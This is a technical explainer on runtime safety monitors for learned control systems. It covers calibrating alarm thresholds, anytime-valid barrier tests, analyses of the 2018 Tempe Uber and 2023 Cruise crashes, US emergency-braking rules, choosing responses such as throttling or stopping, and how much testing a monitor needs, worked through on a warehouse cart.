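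Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested both versions on language model output in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). A second model scored each step of a mathematical solution or each part of a conversation, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score beyond a fixed threshold. Both versions kept false alarms within their limits. On the mathematical problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complicated sequential tests, although some of those tests caught more wrong solutions.

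The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a 30% limit on false alarms, monitors that used a separate scoring model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions from one language model, while those that used the model's own word probabilities caught about half. Calibration limits false alarms even when the score is useless, but the monitor then detects almost nothing. These results come from text, so they support the method for setting thresholds but don't show how well a monitor would detect dangerous driving.

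The guarantee assumes that new trips are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. That assumption fails if the engineers recorded all the trips in a quiet January and the cart also works in December, when the aisles are full. Perhaps 5% of safe trips then exceed the threshold. Retraining the network, moving the camera or changing the shelves can have the same effect. More recordings from January wouldn't help, so the engineers have to include the new conditions in the recordings or recalibrate after each change. Checks within a trip don't have to be independent of each other, because each trip contributes only its highest score.

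Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that limits missed hazards, the limit the cart's engineers have to meet first. It needs recordings of dangerous trips, at least 99 for a 1% limit. The engineers should use only the scores from before the latest useful trigger time, because a high score after that comes too late to help. Few warehouses have that many dangerous recordings. Staged tests and simulations can supply them, but these recordings are exchangeable with recordings of real accidents only to the extent that the staged or simulated events resemble real ones.

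### Anytime-valid tests

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the number of readings is fixed in advance. A monitor checks after every reading and stops at the first alarm, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, no matter when the monitor stops.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* applies this idea to a learned barrier function *B*. Unlike the barrier *h* described earlier, *B* is low in safe states and at least 1 outside the safe set. *B* must not rise on average from one step to the next while the machine operates. If this condition holds and *B* starts at 0.1, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most 10%. The condition may fail after deployment because engineers fitted *B* to limited data.

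The test works like a series of bets against the condition. The monitor starts with a capital *M* of 1 and chooses a stake *λ* before each new reading. After the reading, it updates the capital:

new *M* = old *M* × (1 + *λ* × change in *B*)

With a stake of 4, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the capital by 1.08, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.92. If *B* doesn't rise on average, the capital doesn't grow on average either, so its probability of ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. The stake can depend on all past readings, so the monitor bets more when *B* has been rising and nothing when *B* has been falling.

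The stake can't exceed 1/*B*, or the capital could become negative. This makes the test slow to react to some hazards. If *B* rises steadily from 0.2 to 1, the capital can grow at most fivefold, so it can't reach 20 before *B* reaches 1. The monitor can collect more evidence when *B* fluctuates, because it can gain from each rise and stop betting during the falls.

The team tested the method on simulated systems with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. With a valid barrier and a 5% limit on false alarms, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. With two invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states. The alarm rate of a simpler test, which only compared *B* with its initial value, exceeded 5% for 18–24% of them.

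In one of these systems, 47% of the runs raised an alarm, although none left the safe set. The alarms were correct in that the barrier was invalid, but nobody needed to stop the system. An alarm from this test means there is evidence against the barrier, which does not imply that an accident is approaching.

The team also tested the monitor on a robot arm with a learned control model. They introduced six faults, such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. They compared three ways of setting the alarm threshold over a run of up to 300 steps, with *α* at 10%:

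| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Low at first, then rising | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| High at first, then falling | 10% | 65 |

The best result, a fall from 83 to 19 unsafe runs, came from the setting with the weakest guarantee against false alarms. In that setting, the monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault, but the guarantee would allow them in more than a quarter of such runs. In most of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. The intervention also did not help the faulty arm complete its tasks, which it did in 12 of 180 runs without the monitor and ten with it.

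An anytime-valid test of this kind needs no set of recordings of safe operation, and its guarantee still holds if conditions change, as long as the barrier remains valid. If the change makes the barrier invalid, the limit on alarms no longer applies, which is intended. The test assumes that the monitor measures the state correctly. A drifting sensor can make *B* appear to rise on a healthy machine, or hide a real rise. Other versions make further assumptions. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, one anytime-valid monitor that had to learn probability distributions from data exceeded its false-alarm limit in some settings.

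The guarantee also applies to each run separately. With a 5% limit and 30 trips an hour, the cart could have up to 1.5 false alarms an hour on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in an eight-hour shift to 5%, the engineers could divide the 5% among the shift's 240 trips. The capital would then have to reach 4,800 instead of 20, and the monitor would take longer to detect an invalid barrier.

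### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a delay to the system because it was concerned about false alarms.

| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
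|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 20 m/s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted no conflict |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Classified her as a bicycle; still predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Recognised an emergency and started a 1 s delay |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

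The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

The 1 s delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. For that second, or until the operator took over, the system held back the brakes while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact and started to steer 0.02 s before it. The car hit the woman at 17.4 m/s (39 mph).

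The car covered nearly 19 m during the delay. On the cart, a delay of 1 s would add 3.6 m to the protective distance of 4.47 m. Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision in Tempe. A rough calculation suggests that the impact speed would have been about 8 m/s with immediate braking at 7 m/s², and more than 13 m/s with the limit on how quickly the braking could build up. The system was also designed not to brake hard when that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber later changed this and made the system keep an object's previous positions when its label changed.

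The car, a Volvo XC90, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from two systems. In draft testimony for a Senate committee, NTSB (2019) concluded that switching off Volvo's warning and braking systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

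Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes activated 1.4 s before the predicted impact. The system avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 4.5 m/s (10 mph) in the other three. This suggests that a separate braking system could have helped, but it doesn't prove that Volvo's would have saved her. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors and a constant walking speed. The car was also travelling at close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

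Uber's delay relied on an operator who might not be watching and who received no warning when the delay began. A monitor can safely delay its response only if the machine can still stop afterwards or another protective system is active in the meantime.

### The US rule on false braking

The United States has since adopted a rule that covers both missed hazards and false alarms in emergency braking. A 2021 law directed the US road-safety regulator to require automatic emergency braking in all new passenger vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule applies to vehicles made from 1 September 2029, with one more year for small-volume manufacturers and companies that complete or alter vehicles, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (up to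 date as of 6 August 2026).

Under the false-activation clause, S5.3, automatic braking in specified tests must not add a peak deceleration of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to what manual braking would produce. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, lists two test scenarios. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two vehicles outside its path.

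These tests cover known causes of false braking, such as radar reflections from flat metal, but they don't limit how often a car may brake falsely on the road. They take place on a dry track in clear weather, without bridges or overhead signs. A car that brakes needlessly once every 1,000 km could pass both tests. A car that brakes gently for the steel plate also passes, as long as the added deceleration stays below the limit.

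The requirements for real hazards are much broader. The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from any test speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver, and further tests use moving vehicles and pedestrians. The rule also restricts switching the system off. One exception, which resembles the arrangement in Tempe, lets a manufacturer allow deactivation when another active vehicle system would impair emergency braking.

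The rule doesn't apply to the warehouse cart, whose full braking of about 0.15 g would never reach the rule's 0.25 g limit. But the engineers can borrow the idea of testing for false braking under fixed conditions. They can drive the cart over reflective floor tape, past a loose flap of plastic wrap and between two stacks of pallets, and require that it doesn't brake when its path is clear. They should repeat these tests and the hazard tests after every change to the trigger, because a change that prevents false braking at the plastic wrap could also make the monitor react too late to a person.

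## Throttling, stopping and resuming operation

The trigger determines when the monitor acts. The response determines how much a false alarm costs and whether a correct alarm protects anyone. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to strongest:

| Response | Example on the cart | Hazards it reduces | How fast it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Sound a horn | People who haven't noticed the cart | Early enough for a person to react |
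| Limit speed or force | Drive at 1.0 m/s at most | Collisions, and the injuries they cause | Before the cart is too fast for the free distance |
| Restrict permitted actions | Refuse to reverse | Commands that are dangerous in the present situation | Before the next command reaches the motors |
| Switch to the fallback | Disconnect the network | Wrong commands of any kind | While the state is still recoverable |
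| Stop | Brake to a standstill | Dangers that come from movement | Brakes act within 0.25 s; standstill takes up to 1.33 s more |
| Cut power | Motors lose current, brakes close | Failures of the monitor or the drive electronics | Brakes act within 0.18 s of the last watchdog reset |

A warning doesn't change the cart's behaviour, so it works only if somebody reacts. If a worker needs 1 s to react and keeps walking towards a cart moving at full speed, the two get 3.6 m closer in that time. The horn therefore has to sound when they are about 8 m apart to leave room for a stop.

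The cart's fallback is to stop. On the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues used, the fallback keeps the rod balanced, whereas stopping the motor would let it fall.

The response also has to fit the cause of the alarm. Worn brakes only lower the cart's speed limit, but an outdated scan stops the cart, because even a slow cart can hit someone if the monitor has no current distance. Darvishi (2026) argues in *From Sensors to Silicon* that the wrong response can leave a correctly detected failure in place or even worsen it. For example, a network's confidence may drop because of a drifting sensor, an unfamiliar input or an overheated processor, and a backup sensor helps only in the first case. Darvishi proposes a controller that estimates the cause, chooses an action within limits on delay, energy and remaining risk, and checks whether the action worked.

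The cart's monitor has no time to diagnose a fault when a person is 3 m ahead, so the engineers assign a response to each alarm in advance. The monitor can still check whether the cart is braking, and it cuts the power if the wheel speed isn't falling when the brakes should have taken hold. Noticing the failure takes one more check, and the brakes take another 80 ms to close. In those 130 ms, a cart at full speed and a person walking towards it get almost 0.5 m closer, so the engineers have to allow for that extra distance for the power cut to work as a backup.

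### A speed limit that depends on distance

A slower cart needs a shorter protective distance, so the monitor can also work backwards from the free distance *d* to the highest safe speed. Solving the protective-distance formula for speed gives:

highest speed = √((*w* + *at*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *wt* − 0.1 m)) − (*w* + *at*)

As before, *w* is the person's speed of 1.6 m/s, *a* the braking deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and *t* the delay of 0.25 s. The last two columns give the deceleration the cart needs to stay within the limit as the distance shrinks:

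| Free distance | Speed limit | Braking needed if the person stands still | Braking needed if the person walks towards the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.47 m | 2.00 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 1.36 m/s² |
| 4.00 m | 1.82 m/s | 0.72 m/s² | 1.35 m/s² |
| 3.00 m | 1.40 m/s | 0.62 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² |
| 2.00 m | 0.92 m/s | 0.48 m/s² | 1.31 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s² | 1.26 m/s² |
| 0.50 m | 0 | – | – |

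If the person stands still, the cart uses at most half of its braking power to slow down. If the person walks towards it, the cart needs up to 90%, so throttling is then almost the same as a full stop.

The limit also has to allow for the delay. A limit based on the present distance takes effect up to 0.25 s later, when the cart and the person may be 0.9 m closer. The cart would then be moving too fast for the new distance, and the monitor would have to brake it to a standstill. To avoid this, the monitor can start slowing a full-speed cart when the person is 5.37 m away and keep 4.47 m as the trigger for full braking.

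The new limit also conflicts slightly with the slowing rule, which gives the cart 1.3 s to slow to 0.5 m/s once something is nearer than 2.5 m. A cart that follows the limit exactly as it approaches someone standing still takes about 1.6 s to slow down that much. The engineers can fix this by capping the limit at 0.5 m/s for all distances below 2.5 m.

### When throttling is cheaper than stopping

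Suppose a loose flap of plastic wrap produces a false reading of 3.0 m for half a second while the cart is moving at 2.0 m/s. A monitor that enforces the speed limit brakes the cart to 1.4 m/s, and the cart then accelerates again at 1.0 m/s², losing 0.18 s. A monitor that always brakes to a standstill delays the cart by 1.67 s, plus the time it stands still. If a person has to release the cart, the false alarm may delay it by 20 s.

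Both monitors brake equally hard at first, so throttling is no less safe here. It also causes less delay, because the time lost in braking and accelerating grows with the square of the change in speed.

An early, mild limit is also a good response to a weak warning. If a camera-based check flags an image as unusual, the monitor can limit the cart to 1.5 m/s for 4 s, which delays it by about 1.1 s. Even 72 false warnings an hour would delay the cart by little more than a minute in total, compared with 24 minutes if each warning triggered a 20 s stop. If the warning is correct, the cart is already slower when the danger appears, and its protective distance has fallen from 4.47 to 3.23 m.

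Throttling is dangerous when it delays a stop that is already necessary. Suppose a person is walking towards the cart and, when they are 4.47 m away, the monitor brakes gently at 0.5 m/s² for one second before braking fully. The cart hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. With full braking from the start, it would have stopped 0.1 m short of the person. Throttling therefore has to begin outside the protective distance, and the monitor must be able to skip it if someone first appears closer than that.

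### The rover's three zones

Nesti and colleagues tested a stepped version of such a limit on their rover, which drove along a corridor course about 20 m long with two turns. The monitor used the laser scanner's distances straight ahead and at 45° to either side. It divided the space around the rover into three zones:

| Where the nearest obstacle is | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Passes on the network's commands unchanged |
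| Outer zone | Limits speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Middle zone | Limits speed to 1.0 m/s |
| Inner zone | Stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop |

The team set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. To test the front zones, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of 3 m/s and drove the rover at an obstacle. The zones slowed the rover in steps, and it stopped without a collision.

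In normal operation, the network could not command more than 1 m/s, so the two speed limits never took effect and the monitor could intervene only by stopping the rover. The team therefore created two dangerous situations, one of them by throwing a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms, the time between two scans, but the rover still needed its braking distance after that.

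In the other, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, so the network could request up to 2 m/s. The rover completed the course without a safety stop. The monitor limited the rover's speed in both turns and also on the straight, where the rover weaved and came too close to the walls.

The side zones had to be small because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues considered small zones sufficient because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover didn't hit a wall in the run they describe, one run is weak evidence that the side zones work at 2 m/s. The monitor could address this by enforcing the 1 m/s limit itself.

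### Throttling a network that wasn't trained for it

Nesti and colleagues think the weaving probably arose because the network had never driven so fast in training. If so, the speed limiter did not cause it. But a limiter can cause similar problems, because the network learned to drive with its commands taking full effect.

Suppose the cart enters a bend at 2.0 m/s and its network commands a turn rate of 1 radian per second, which produces a curve with a radius of 2 m. If the monitor halves the speed but not the turn rate, the radius shrinks to 1 m and the cart turns into the rack on the inside of the bend. The monitor has to reduce both by the same proportion to keep the cart on its path.

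A network that retains information from earlier images may respond to the monitor's speed limit as it would to a slope and command more and more power. When the monitor lifts the limit, the cart lurches forward. Limiting acceleration after every restriction prevents this. Engineers can also include random speed limits in training and give the network the current limit as an input. They still have to test the network under each limit, because the monitor will throttle it in the most difficult situations.

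### Rapid switching

Suppose a stepped rule limits the cart to 1.0 m/s whenever something is nearer than 4.5 m, and the cart is following a worker who walks at 1.5 m/s. At full speed the cart catches up, and at 1.0 m/s it falls behind. It therefore stays about 4.5 m behind the worker, where an error of a few centimetres can switch the limit on or off. The constant speed changes cause wear and make it hard for people nearby to tell what the cart will do next.

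Hysteresis means using a stricter condition for lifting a restriction than for imposing it. For example, the monitor could impose a speed limit at 4.5 m and lift it only at 5.0 m. The gap has to be wider than the measurement error, and a wider gap makes switching less frequent. The worker needs about a second to gain the extra half metre, so the cart still changes speed every second or two. A limit that varies continuously with distance works better here, because the cart can settle at the worker's speed.

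A fluttering piece of plastic can make the reading jump from 3 m to 20 m and back, and hysteresis doesn't prevent this because the jumps are so large. For such cases, engineers set a minimum holding time, for example by keeping the limit in force until three seconds have passed without a new warning. The holding time must delay only the lifting of a restriction, so that the monitor can still tighten the limit at once if a person appears during those three seconds.

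A latched stop, like the one in the rover's inner zone, stays in force until a person clears it. It suits faults that the monitor can't confirm are gone, such as failed brakes or contact with the bumper. If the cart stops because someone is crossing the aisle, it can restart by itself once the way is clear. If every stop latched, staff might have to clear dozens of harmless stops a day and start pressing the button without looking.

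Before the cart moves again, the monitor should require a fresh scan and a command that the network computed after the stop. Otherwise the cart might carry out a command meant for a situation that no longer exists. The cart can then travel the first few metres at 0.5 m/s, in case the cause of the stop is still there.

### When stopping is unsafe

Standing still is not a safe state for every machine. A drone can hover instead of cutting its motors, but only until the battery runs low, so hovering only gives it time to find a landing site. Hovering also requires a working measurement of the drone's position. If that measurement caused the alarm, the drone needs another fallback, such as a slow descent.

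A car in traffic can endanger others by stopping. If it brakes hard from 30 m/s, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 s and brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 45 m. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. They explain that many designs use it anyway because it is hard to build a simple controller for a machine that needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. The usual alternatives to such a controller are emergency braking and handing control to a person.

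A car can also pull over to the side of the road, which is often safer than stopping in its lane. To do this, its software must correctly detect where the kerb is and whether the car's path is clear. An error in either makes the manoeuvre itself hazardous.

### The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi moved to the right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over out of traffic. The distance was about 20 feet (6 m), according to the investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator.

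The taxi's software included a subsystem that detected collisions and determined whether the taxi should pull over or stay where it was. This depended on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. The subsystem classified this impact as a side collision and commanded the taxi to pull over.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises its findings. The woman had dropped out of the laser scanner's view, and the taxi drove on at 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s). A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs until the final stop, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. Fox Business also reports that the taxi failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling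 over would therefore have achieved little even if the taxi had interpreted the collision correctly.

All these accounts depend on Cruise to some degree. Cruise wrote the recall report and, with its owner General Motors, was Quinn Emanuel's client. The law firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but did not review the vehicles' safety. Exponent's analysis is public only in redacted form, and Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, relies mostly on the same two reports. The sequence of events is not in serious doubt, but outsiders can't fully check why the software misread the collision.

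Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with an update, the taxi would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles.

Whether a stopped vehicle stays put or moves should depend on the harm each choice would cause if it were wrong. On a city street, a taxi that wrongly stays put blocks a lane, but one that wrongly moves may drag someone. After a collision with a person, the software should therefore move the vehicle only if it has positive evidence that the space under and around it is clear. A scan that shows nobody is not enough, because a person under the vehicle can be outside every sensor's view. The choice is harder on a motorway, because other vehicles may hit a stationary car at high speed.

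The same applies to the cart, whose scanner could miss a person lying on the floor. Contact with the bumper should latch the stop and block all movement, even a short reverse to clear the aisle. Only someone who has looked under the cart should be able to release the stop.

### Correcting the perception instead

All the responses so far restrict what the machine does. Another approach is to correct the faulty measurement and let the machine continue. Ferreira and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as removing fog from an image, switching to a backup sensor or examining part of the scene at higher resolution. Most of them work only if the monitor can identify what went wrong. If the image contains a kind of object the network was never trained to recognise, cleaning up the image won't produce the right answer.

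*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) corrects a perception network's state estimates without identifying the cause of their errors. A second network is trained on pairs of true states and estimates, collected in a simulator in varied weather, to return a set of true states that could have produced each estimate. During operation, the system finds the states in this set from which the controller could still keep the car safe, and passes the most dangerous of them to the controller. For example, if the camera estimates 30 m to the car ahead and the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33 m, the controller acts on 24 m, provided it could still keep the car safe at that distance.

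If the set always contains the true state, and an action that is safe in the more dangerous state is also safe in the true one, this keeps the car safe. Miao and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios:

| Source of the measurements | Safe scenarios | Unsafe scenarios |
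|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurements from the simulator | 54 | 0 |
| Camera-based networks | 9 | 45 |
| Camera-based networks with correction | 42 | 12 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe. In the other 12, the set did not always contain the true state. It contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, leaving about one estimate in 11 without protection. Nine of the 12 failures involved one controller, and another controller had none.

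The corrected car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than a car with perfect measurements, a small delay compared with repeated stops. Miao and colleagues chose extreme weather for five of the six conditions, so the share of unsafe scenarios is a poor guide to ordinary driving. They did not test the method on a real car.

Correction depends on a second learned network, and the method has no way to signal when that network's set is wrong. On the cart, it would also have nothing to correct if the camera network missed a person completely. A speed limit based on the laser scanner avoids both problems, but it slows the cart even when the camera is right. The engineers can use corrected camera distances to drive more smoothly while keeping the scanner's limit in force regardless of the camera's output.

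### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person works only if they have time to understand the situation. Ferreira and colleagues call handing over control hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. The operator in Tempe had been looking down and reacted too late. If a remote supervisor needs 10 s to take over, the cart travels 20 m at full speed in that time, and a car at 30 m/s travels 300 m.

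The Cruise filing describes notes from the company's internal interviews about the San Francisco crash. According to the notes, one remote operator saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, while another saw the taxi already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. If the notes are accurate, remote staff were watching the video when the taxi began the wrong manoeuvre but did not stop it in time.

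The machine therefore has to stay safe by itself until a person has confirmed the takeover. The cart can stop first, then call the supervisor and stay where it is if nobody answers. A car can't wait in a motorway lane, so it needs a fallback that can slow down and reach a safe place without help. If its fallback can't do that, the engineers have to keep the car off motorways.

The supervisor also needs enough information to decide whether the cart can move again. An alarm that shows only "obstacle detected" makes it easy to click "resume" without checking. The screen should show which rule stopped the cart, the last few seconds before the stop and a current view of the floor around it. If the cameras can't show the space beneath the cart, somebody has to walk over and look.

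## Testing the monitor and keeping its approval valid

The cart's engineers have now chosen the monitor's rules, hardware, trigger and response. Before the monitor may protect people in the warehouse, they need evidence that these parts work together on the real machine. They can gather it in five stages, starting with tests that are cheap and easy to repeat:

| Stage | What the engineers learn | What the stage can miss |
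|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded data | When the monitor would have triggered | What would have happened after the trigger |
| Inject faults | How the monitor reacts to broken sensors, programs and messages | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Simulate the cart with and without the monitor | How many collisions the monitor prevents or causes | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as wheel slip |
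| Run on the target hardware under load | Whether checks and commands arrive in time | Rare delays and unexpected surroundings |
| Run in the warehouse without authority to act | How often the monitor triggers in real use | Whether its interventions work, and most rare hazards |

### Running the five stages

Replay gives misleading results if the test data resemble the tuning data too closely. The cart's scanner produces 20 scans a second, so neighbouring scans are almost identical. If the engineers split the scans at random, the test set will consist mostly of near copies of scans in the tuning set. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026) recommends separating the sets by user, environment or recording session. The engineers can tune on some aisles and days and test on others. They should replay the complete decision rule, including persistence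 rules and holding times, because these determine how the cart responds to a flickering signal.

The engineers can inject faults by freezing the scanner's output, pulling out a cable, hanging the monitor's program or replacing the distance with NaN. The NaN test is worth doing early because any "less than" comparison with NaN is false in standard computer arithmetic, so a rule that brakes when the distance is below a limit lets the cart drive on. In a report on safety arguments for the UK's defence science laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest basing injected faults on known incidents, but this doesn't cover faults nobody has encountered yet.

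Simulation can show whether a monitor's intervention prevents an accident, provided the runs with and without the monitor contain the same hazard. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, recorded each trip of a simulated car without its monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded driving commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last 2 s before the recorded crash. If the monitor had been able to brake from the start, a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

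This method can't reveal accidents that the monitor causes, for example when a car brakes hard for no reason and another hits it from behind. The cart's engineers therefore need a second set of runs in which the monitor can intervene at any time.

The engineers feed simulated scans and images to the cart's own computers while the chip is hot and the network is at full load. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this lets engineers test dangerous situations at little risk, but that the inputs may be unrealistic and the simulated machine may respond faster or slower than the real one. Darvishi adds that engineers have to repeat the accuracy tests after quantisation, which stores a neural network's numbers with fewer bits and changes its results slightly.

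In the last stage, the monitor reads the live sensors and logs what it would do, but its commands don't reach the motors. Meanwhile, something else, such as an attendant with a stop button, has to protect people. The logs give a realistic count of false alarms, but they contain few real hazards, and people may behave differently around a cart with an attendant. So before they give the monitor authority, the engineers should also drive the cart at a dummy in a closed aisle, with the monitor operating the real brakes.

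### Why a detector score does not establish safety

The TERMon experiments showed that a monitor can have a good area under the ROC curve and still detect poorly at the threshold the machine uses. The score also does not account for time, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists the alarm time as a separate measure.

Suppose a detector's score jumps when a person is within 1 m of the cart and stays low otherwise. If every dangerous recording includes a person that close and no harmless one does, the area under the curve is a perfect 1.0. But at full speed the cart needs 1.83 m to stop, so it would hit every one of those people.

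The experiments in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) only rank recorded runs of a robot-control model by how likely they were to fail. The paper distinguishes this from a test for deployment, which it argues must measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time on independent runs, with thresholds calibrated on separate data.

A monitor can also be good at detecting altered inputs but poor at finding the classifier's errors. In an image classification experiment, Guerin and colleagues compared a monitor that used the classifier's internal features with one that used features from a separate network. The second monitor was much better at finding images with altered brightness, but neither did well at finding the classifier's errors. The second rejected 49% of all images and caught 57% of the errors. The first rejected 23% of the images and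 caught 23% of the errors, which is what random rejection would achieve.

In their pedestrian simulations, Guerin and colleagues found that even a monitor that detects errors well may prevent fewer accidents than its score suggests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) criticises the tendency to treat such metrics as a guarantee of safety instead of examining the whole system.

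### Dual Stress: braking at the alarm

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, August 2026) went further than most studies by testing what happened when a simulated one-tenth-scale car braked at the alarm. Every 50 ms, the car's controller planned the next 1.1 s by choosing the best-scoring plan that kept a set distance from the other cars. This calculation also produces a multiplier for each distance rule, which measures how much the score would improve if the rule were slightly looser. Dual stress is a weighted sum of these multipliers, so it is high when the car has difficulty avoiding a collision.

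A test with six pairs of runs shows how dual stress differs from distance. In each pair, another car cut in front in exactly the same way, with the neighbouring lane open in one run and blocked in the other. Dual stress stayed at zero when the lane was open and rose to about 14 when it was blocked.

Chahine and colleagues compared this alarm with a set of 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. They tuned both on 500 scenarios of crossing traffic, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless ones. Then they fixed the thresholds and ran 2,000 new scenarios. Of the 316 collisions, 309 were still avoidable by braking after the first time step. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment at which braking could prevent contact:

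| Timely alarm from | Collisions | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual stress only | 85 | 28% |
| The 15 detectors only | 18 | 6% |
| Both | 128 | 41% |
| Neither | 78 | 25% |

In a rerun of the 85 scenarios in which only dual stress gave a timely alarm, the car braked fully from the alarm onwards and avoided a collision in 82 of them. This is much stronger evidence than a detection rate because it includes the response to the alarm.

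Chahine and colleagues did not run matched controls, in which the car brakes the same way at moments without an alarm. In crossing traffic, a car that brakes at almost any moment reaches the crossing point later and may miss the other car by luck. Without these controls, the results don't show how much of the success came from the alarm's timing. The 82 successes also don't represent all 309 collisions, because 78 of them had no timely alarm. In those 78, the best alarm came a median of 0.05 s too late.

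The researchers then repeated the 2,000 scenarios under eleven disturbances without changing any threshold. Six altered the car's friction, mass, or motor and brake force. Under these, dual stress alone gave the timely alarm in 23–28% of the avoidable collisions, about as often as before. The other five degraded the measurements. With a measurement delay of 100 ms, the share fell to 20%, and avoidable collisions rose from 309 to 969. The share can therefore stay fairly stable even when the car becomes much more dangerous. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the disturbed runs, and its braking test covers only undisturbed runs.

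The tests all ran in simulation, with other cars that never changed speed or direction. The signal also comes from inside the controller, and a neural network like the cart's doesn't produce it. The cart's engineers can still copy the method. They can fix the thresholds before looking at the test data, brake at the alarm, and add the control runs.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the engineers want to claim that the monitor causes less than one false full stop per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were exactly one per 1,000 hours, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours would be:

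e^(−*T*/1000)

This falls to 5% at *T* = 2,996 hours. About 3,000 hours without a false stop therefore support the claim with 95% confidence.

For detection, suppose the monitor caught exactly 95% of hazards. The probability of catching *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 detections in a row support a detection rate of at least 95%. The engineers had decided to accept at most one missed hazard in 100, which takes 299 in a row. The tests have to be longer if the plan allows for failures:

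| Claim, with 95% confidence | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one false stop per 1,000 hours | 2,996 hours | 4,744 hours | 6,296 hours |
| At least 95% of hazards detected | 59 tests | 93 tests | 124 tests |
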